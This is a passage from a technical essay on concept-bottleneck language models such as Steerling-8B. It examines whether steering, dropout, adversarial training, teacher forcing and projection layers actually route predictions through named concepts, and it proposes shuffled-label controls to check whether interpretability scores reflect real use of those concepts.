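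The two short runs in the table of scores isolate the effect of this practice, since both used 10 billion tokens of the same data. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without practice, and only to 1.244 with it. Practice improved quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139, so it seems to have mainly helped the model write well while being steered. The fully mid-trained model had a similar concept score, 1.247, but lower quality. Its harmonic mean of 1.148 was just below the 1.156 that prompting had achieved before mid-training.

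The practice helps with testing because a model that has often been exposed to injected vectors is less likely to respond to them merely for being unfamiliar.

But training a model to respond to injections also makes steering weaker evidence that it normally uses its concepts. Take a model that computes $y = h + ws$, where $s$ is the strength of an injection and $w$ starts at 0. Ordinary text has $s = 0$, so the ordinary token loss doesn't change $w$. A loss that rewards the right words after an injection will make $w$ large. The trained model can then be steered very well, yet it computes exactly what it did before on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate a dormant path, and the express loss can train such a path into the model. Steerling-8B's scores are compatible with this, but also with injected vectors sharing a path with concepts that arise naturally,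 in which case training on injections could strengthen normal use as well.

The respond loss also undermines the check on inactive concepts. After steering practice, a single injection with $\gamma = 1$ activated the target concept. Because training makes $k_c$ rise whenever the vector is injected, a rise in $k_c$ alongside a change in the text no longer suggests that one caused the other. The pretrained checkpoint is therefore a better place to look for a bypass. For the final model, researchers could leave some concepts out of the steering practice and test only those. A good score would show that the model can respond to injection without having practiced on each concept, but it would still only measure a response to injection.

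### The model's own parameter

Guide Labs rejects the claim that its steering resembles steering in any other model. Other methods have to estimate a concept's direction from a finished model's hidden states, and the estimate varies with the method. In Steerling-8B, the direction is $K_c$, a parameter the model uses in its predictions, so Madsen and colleagues argue that they inject something the model already relies on.

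This is an advantage over searching for the direction that changes the output most, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found can greatly inflate an effect. Nobody chose $K_c$ through such a search, and before mid-training no loss had trained it to work as a steering vector.

Still, the model uses $K_c$ only in the concept layer, after the last transformer layer. Steering adds it to earlier layers, where it has no assigned role. The model also multiplies $K_c$ by the concept's predicted strength, whereas steering replaces both that strength and the vector's length with a chosen $\gamma$. Madsen and colleagues caution that a direction found by a probe may be useful for steering even if the model doesn't use it to predict. The same caution applies to a direction stored in the model's weights.

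Guide Labs has also described suppressing a concept inside the concept layer, which Nguyen presents as removing the concept's contribution before it can influence the text. Nguyen gives the example of a tenant trying to recover a deposit. This would be the right kind of test if the residual were held fixed, but the post's benchmark measures only injection. The later method lowers the logits of the words a concept favours but leaves alone the words it disfavours, because subtracting the whole effect promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". This may well produce better text, but it doesn't reverse what the concept contributed.

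### What steering does establish

The CoCoMix examples make it unlikely that the later layers ignore the concept vector. The Steerling-8B benchmark shows that steering with many of the concept vectors produces text on the named topic, even after several more layers of processing, which is evidence that the names suit the vectors. Steering is also useful to a developer who wants more or less of some topic, and who may not care how the model would have written without it.

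The distinction matters more when developers use steering to confirm an explanation. Madsen and colleagues propose finding the concepts behind an unwanted output and then correcting it by steering. Suppose the explanation attributes an answer full of legal terms to the concept "legal language", and suppressing that concept removes them. Suppression would also have removed the terms if they had come entirely from the residual, because it lowers the logits of legal words regardless of what raised them. Developers can test the explanation better by suppressing another concept that favours the same words but scored near zero in the explanation. If that removes the terms equally well, the success of the first correction is no evidence that the explanation was right.

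## Can training force the computation through the concepts, and at what cost?

Training on the token loss alone does little to make a model use its own concept predictions. Developers can make the path that bypasses them less useful during training, or remove that path from the architecture. Methods that keep the path seem to have reduced capability only slightly so far, but none of them guarantees that the output depends on the named concepts.

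### Taking concept information out of the bypass

In the text generator of Sun and colleagues, a concept layer and a layer of unlabelled units both feed a final linear layer that computes the logits. To stop the final layer from getting everything it needs from the unlabelled units, the researchers use adversarial training, in which two networks learn opposite goals. A small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, and those units learn to make it fail. If $q_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives concept $i$, the unlabelled units minimise

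$$\sum_i q_i \ln q_i ,$$

which is lowest when every concept gets the same probability. If this works, the unlabelled units no longer reveal whether a text is about sport, and words that depend on the topic have to get it from the concept layer. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

They applied the method to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and used the class labels of four datasets as concepts. To measure steerability, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The chance level below assumes that unsteered text is spread evenly across the classes.

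| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Steerability without adversary | With adversary | Perplexity without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% | 35.1 | 37.6 |

Steerability improved much more than concept accuracy, which changed by less than half a percentage point on every dataset, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the difference between the two versions. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the adversary as close to random, which fits the film reviews but understates the results on the other three datasets.

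The perplexity here is an ordinary Llama 3 model's perplexity on the generated text, so it measures how natural the text looks, not how well the new model predicts real text. Sun and colleagues consider differences of this size unimportant because broken text can have a perplexity of around 500. That seems fair for three of the datasets, where the adversary raised perplexity by 2% to 7%, but on film reviews the adversary nearly doubled it.

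Another training choice may cause part of the problem that the adversary corrects. Sun and colleagues penalise large weights between the concept layer and the tokens, which keeps explanations short, but their formula has no such penalty for the unlabelled units. The penalty therefore favours the bypass through those units over the route through the concepts.

The method would be hard to extend to a long list of concepts. An unlabelled unit that favours "defendant" over "goalkeeper" carries information about whether the passage is legal, so it could not exist if training removed all information about the concept "legal language" from the unlabelled units. With 14 broad concepts, the unlabelled units can still make most word choices, but with 33,732, nearly every word choice reveals some concept. The named concepts would then have to carry almost all the information needed to choose words,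 which would put them under much more pressure to leak.

### Information that a linear test misses

Steerling-8B has no adversary. Its independence loss penalises covariance between the named part $\hat k$ and the discovered part $\hat u$, and during pretraining only the discovered part changes in response. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the logits are linear in the concepts. If the named and discovered terms of a logit, $n_y$ and $d_y$, don't covary, the variance of their sum splits cleanly:

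$$\mathrm{Var}(n_y + d_y) = \mathrm{Var}(n_y) + \mathrm{Var}(d_y).$$

But the softmax that follows is not linear. Suppose the discovered part adds 3 to the logit of "prosecutor" and subtracts 3 from the logit of "plaintiff" in criminal passages, does the opposite in civil passages, and adds nothing elsewhere. If criminal and civil passages are equally common, its average effect on each word is zero in both legal and other passages. Its covariance with "legal language" is therefore zero, and a linear classifier like the one Sun and colleagues use couldn't detect the concept either.

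But if the two words would otherwise have logits of 0, their combined weight in the softmax is

$$e^{3} + e^{-3} \approx 20.1$$

in a legal passage, compared with 2 elsewhere. The discovered part has made a legal word about ten times as likely relative to all other words, without any help from the named concept. Training a nonlinear classifier on the finished bypass would expose this case.

Even the independence loss, a linear measure, rose at full scale. It stayed low for most of pretraining, then climbed sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7 and ended at 1.907. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two schedules that became harder at the same time. The share of masked tokens was increasing towards 80%, and the model was relying more on its own concept predictions and less on true labels. Their smaller test runs had shown no such rise.

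The independence loss fell by 19%, to 1.546, during mid-training. Madsen and colleagues credit the new penalty on the residual term, but they also changed the masking, the use of true labels, the number of active concepts and the dropout rate in that stage, so we can't tell which change was responsible. In their smaller models, a final stage that phased out the true labels, limited the active concepts and lowered the learning rate cut the loss by much more, a factor of 3 to 10, apparently without the new penalty. After mid-training, the loss rose again during instruction training, even though the new penalty was still used.

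### Making the residual term unreliable

Madsen and colleagues use the name "residual domination" for a model that makes most of its predictions through the residual term $\varepsilon$. Their main defence is dropout. Besides zeroing random entries of $\varepsilon$ at rate $p$, standard dropout divides the surviving ones by $1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. This adds random noise to the logit of token $y$, with variance

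$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \varepsilon_j^2\, W_{yj}^2 .$$

Noise makes predictions worse, so the model benefits from a smaller residual. The rate was 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training, so for the same residual, the variance was almost four times as large in mid-training.

Dropout is also necessary for the token loss to train the named concepts' vectors, at least as Madsen and colleagues write the equations. Without it, lengthening a concept's vector $K_i$ changes $\hat k$ and $\varepsilon$ by opposite amounts, so the output stays the same. The concept loss doesn't train these vectors either, because it depends only on the predicted strengths. When dropout removes an entry of $\varepsilon$, the changes no longer cancel in that entry, so the output depends on $\hat k$ there.

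In the two-entry example from the discussion of Steerling-8B, $h = (3, 1)$ and $W_y = (1, 1)$, so the logit is 4. With the original named part, the residual is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and dropout at 0.3 adds noise to the logit with a standard deviation of 0.46. With the arbitrary named part, the residual is $(3.5, -3.5)$ and the standard deviation rises to 3.24. Dropout therefore penalises meaningless concepts, unless the discovered part learns to make up the difference, in which case the residual and the noise are both zero.

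So dropout makes the model rely less on the residual term, but it doesn't favour the named concepts over the discovered ones. In their scaling experiments, Madsen and colleagues also list a dropout rate of 0.1 for the network that predicts the named concepts. If anything, that would teach a model to rely less on them. Dropping the discovered part and the residual together would encourage the model to use the named concepts, since it would sometimes have to choose words from them alone, but it would probably also make the text worse.

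### Training with the true concepts

Teacher forcing replaces a model's predictions with the correct values during training. Steerling-8B's training does this with probability $\alpha$, using labels in place of the predicted strengths of the named concepts. The token loss can't push extra information into a value that comes from a label, so this protects against leakage, as independent training does for image classifiers. It also protects the output layer from bad concept predictions early in training.

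The discovered concepts have no labels. Training therefore replaces the discovered part with whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the true named part $\hat k^{\mathrm{GT}}$. When both substitutions happen together, they give

$$\hat k^{\mathrm{GT}} + (h - \hat k^{\mathrm{GT}}) = h .$$

The sum equals the original hidden state whatever the concept vectors are, and dropout has nothing left to remove. In those cases the model trains as an ordinary transformer. This probably helps stability, but it puts no pressure on the model to use its concepts.

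The labels also describe whole chunks of text, so the true named part is the same at every position in a chunk. It can favour legal words throughout a legal passage, but the model has to rely on the discovered part and the residual to choose "judge" at one position and "defendant" at another.

Madsen and colleagues planned to lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 for both kinds of concept and stop there. In test runs with about a billion parameters, going lower had made the named concepts' favoured tokens match their names less well, with no gain in capability. During mid-training, they lowered it from 0.5 to 0 for the named concepts and used no substitution for the discovered ones. This matches normal use, where no labels are available, but teacher forcing no longer prevents the token loss from reshaping the concept strengths in the last stages of training.

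The limit of 32 active named concepts per position, which began in mid-training, reduces the damage somewhat. Thirty-two values can't encode a hidden state of 4,096 entries in the way that thousands of values could. But the choice of which 32 concepts are active can itself carry information:

$$\log_2 \binom{33{,}732}{32} \approx 364 \text{ bits}.$$

Picking one token from Steerling-8B's vocabulary of 100,281 takes fewer than 17 bits. The concept loss discourages activating unrelated concepts as a code, so a real model would use only a small part of the concepts' capacity to encode tokens. But even a short list of active concepts could carry information that their names don't describe.

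### What it costs to remove the residual

Removing $\varepsilon$ from the architecture would raise concept contribution to 100% by definition, since the score compares the concept terms with this residual. Madsen and colleagues tried this in their test runs but kept the residual because they judged the loss of capability too large.

The size of the concept layer suggests why. The discovered concepts share 256 directions, so they can vary in at most 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The 32 active named concepts add at most 32 more. For any given set of active concepts, the two parts together span at most 288 dimensions, and without $\varepsilon$ the model would lose everything outside them.

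This seems to conflict with Guide Labs' finding that removing the residual from the trained model changed several benchmark scores only a little. But a residual could help a model learn and then matter less after training. Benchmarks with a few possible answers also need fewer distinctions than open-ended text. Developers could test whether the model still needs the residual late in training by gradually raising the residual's dropout rate to 100% and reporting how the loss changes. If the loss barely moved, they could have a closed channel in a model that predicts almost as well, although the channel would still include the discovered concepts.

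Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty for interpretability as a small, fixed offset, based on comparisons between models with and without a concept module. The models with the module kept the residual, so their concept layers could pass the hidden state through unchanged. We should expect a small penalty from such a layer, so the result doesn't show that the penalty would be small if predictions were forced through concepts.

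The comparisons also leave the concept layer's effect on performance uncertain at Steerling-8B's size. Its validation loss is 2.72. The curve for diffusion models without concepts levels off at 2.66, which would mean the concept layer adds at most 0.06 nats per token. But the 90% interval for that limit runs from about 1.95 to 2.84, and the paper doesn't compare Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained on the same data without concepts. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six other models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and different data, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect either.

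### Projecting into concept space and back

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, close the channel in an existing model without training a concept predictor. They run a text about each concept, such as its name or definition, through the early layers and scale the resulting vector to length 1. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $M$. A new layer then replaces the hidden state with

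$$h' = M^{+} M h .$$

Multiplying by $M$ gives one score per concept, and the pseudo-inverse $M^{+}$ turns the scores back into a hidden state, $h'$. The later layers receive only $h'$.

Whether this restricts the model depends on the number of independent concept vectors. With $h = (3, 1)$ as before, a single concept in the direction $(1, 0)$ gives a score of 3 and the reconstruction $(3, 0)$, which loses the second entry. Adding a concept in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives a second score of 2.6, and the two scores together determine $(3, 1)$ exactly.

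Any two directions that aren't parallel would have recovered the same state, whatever we named them. When the concept vectors span the whole hidden space, the layer only changes coordinates, and the model computes the same thing as before. If they don't span it, the layer removes the part of the state perpendicular to all of them.

Bidusa and Markovitch tested a small sentence encoder whose hidden states have 384 dimensions. They chose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories, favouring those along which the texts varied most. Projecting the hidden states onto these concepts removed at least 284 dimensions. They retrained the layers after the projection to imitate the original model. The results below are for a single concept layer with a general-purpose set of concepts.

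| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy with concept layer | Same answer as original |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.8% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

These scores come from a new classifier trained on each model's output. Reusing the classifier trained on the original model's output lowered accuracy on Yelp to 87.7%.

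This is a real bottleneck with almost no loss in performance, but the tasks have only 2 to 14 possible answers. A hundred numbers that are easily enough for such tasks can still be far too few for choosing among a hundred thousand tokens.

The concepts' names may also matter less than the results suggest. The projection depends only on the space the 100 vectors span, so any other 100 vectors spanning the same space would give the same output for every text. Comparing them with 100 unnamed directions, also chosen for high variance, would show whether the concepts themselves preserve the accuracy.

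Adding concepts to reduce the loss makes the scores harder to edit. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the scores are redundant, so changing one conflicts with keeping the others fixed. The pseudo-inverse then gives the closest achievable scores. If $n$ concept vectors span all $d$ dimensions, a change to one score keeps, on average, a fraction $d/n$ of its size. With Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts and 4,096 dimensions, that would be 12%.

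### Passing edits on to the bypass

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep a bypass but change its contents when someone edits a concept. Their work is on images. The model treats its named concepts and a set of unlabelled variables as jointly normally distributed, and predicts for each image how strongly they vary together. With one concept $c$ and one unlabelled variable $r$, changing the concept's score from its predicted mean $\mu_c$ to $c'$ moves the mean of $r$ to

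$$\mu_r' = \mu_r + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\,(c' - \mu_c).$$

If the concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the unlabelled variable, an edit that raises the score by 3 also raises the unlabelled variable by 2.4. The bypass is then less likely to carry a version of the concept that conflicts with the edit.

The researchers also added a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, which penalizes label errors the model makes after full correction. They tested the model on birds using 22 of the usual 112 attributes and on animals using 9 of 85.

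| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Named concepts only, joint normal distribution | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| With 20 unlabelled variables and the extra loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The unlabelled variables recover the accuracy lost with short concept lists. The model still responds to corrections, and its accuracy on the birds rises above 90% when all 22 attributes are set to their true values.

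Marcou and colleagues also ran a harder, more informative version of the bird experiment, with 500 unlabelled variables instead of 20. Without the extra loss, correcting the attributes had almost no effect on the predicted species. With it, corrections helped about as much as they had with 20 variables. The models all predicted the attributes about equally well. This is direct evidence that a large bypass can make accurate concepts irrelevant to the output, and that training can prevent this. The models with and without the extra loss both passed edits on to the unlabelled variables, so the extra loss explains the different results. Passing edits on wasn't enough by itself when the bypass was large.

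Passing edits on to the unlabelled variables makes the result harder to interpret, though, because an edit can then affect the label either directly or through those variables. A model whose last layer used only the unlabelled variables could still respond to edits. Repeating each edit with the unlabelled variables held fixed would separate the two effects.

Marcou and colleagues also warn that the predicted covariances may be small for a given image, in which case the update does little. The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables, so Steerling-8B's named and discovered concepts would need about 9 billion at every token position, more than the model has parameters.

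### Training on the measure

The forum post about Guide Labs' release attributes the doubt about Steerling-8B's concepts to training their activations to match labels. It calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training can improve a signal without improving what the signal was supposed to indicate.

The objection applies to most of Steerling-8B's published scores, because concept loss and independence loss are training losses, and dropout and the reconstruction loss both push up concept contribution. Madsen and colleagues compute the scores on text that the model didn't train on, which guards against memorisation, but a model can still get a good score through a shortcut, such as using the discovered concepts to make up for bad named ones.

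Training can also make tests based on edits less reliable. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes using corrections to distinguish models that use their concepts from models that merely report them. This is a much better test than accuracy, but his extra loss trains models to do well on it. Marcou and colleagues' model has some protection because its last layer receives only zeros and ones. A corrected value looks the same as a predicted one, so it is harder for the model to learn a special response to edits.

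The best reply to the objection is that the architecture limits how much a score can differ from the property it is meant to measure. In Madsen and colleagues' account, the architecture puts the concepts on the path to the output, and the losses make the model use them. The reply is strong for a closed bottleneck, where the remaining danger is leakage. It is weaker for Steerling-8B, because the residual term can cancel any change in the named part, and the discovered part can replace the named part.

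A control with shuffled labels could show how much of the improvement is real. Developers would train two models in the same way, except that they would shuffle the second model's concept labels between chunks. If the second model also reached a concept contribution of around 85%, the score would not be evidence that the named concepts matter.

Both models would then take the interchange test on the named part alone. Let $a$ be the word that fits a base passage and $b$ the word that fits a source passage, and mark the source's values with a prime. Compared with swapping the whole hidden state, this swap achieves the following share of the move towards $b$:

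$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum (\hat k' - \hat k)^\top (W_b - W_a)}{\sum (h' - h)^\top (W_b - W_a)} .$$

The sums run over many pairs of passages. The share should be close to zero for the model with shuffled labels, because its named part has nothing to do with the text. If the share is clearly higher for the other model, and higher still after a change such as stronger dropout, training has moved more of the prediction into the named concepts. If concept contribution rises but the share doesn't, training has improved only that score. Repeating the test without the residual term would show whether the model can also write from its concepts alone. If it can't, the concept layer might only describe the hidden state.

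The developers would have to avoid using the result to train the model or to choose between versions of it, or the result would become another target to optimize for. They wouldn't need a model as large as Steerling-8B, which took about 161,000 GPU-hours to pretrain. At the same rate, two models trained with as much compute as the largest in the scaling experiments would need roughly 1,500 GPU-hours.
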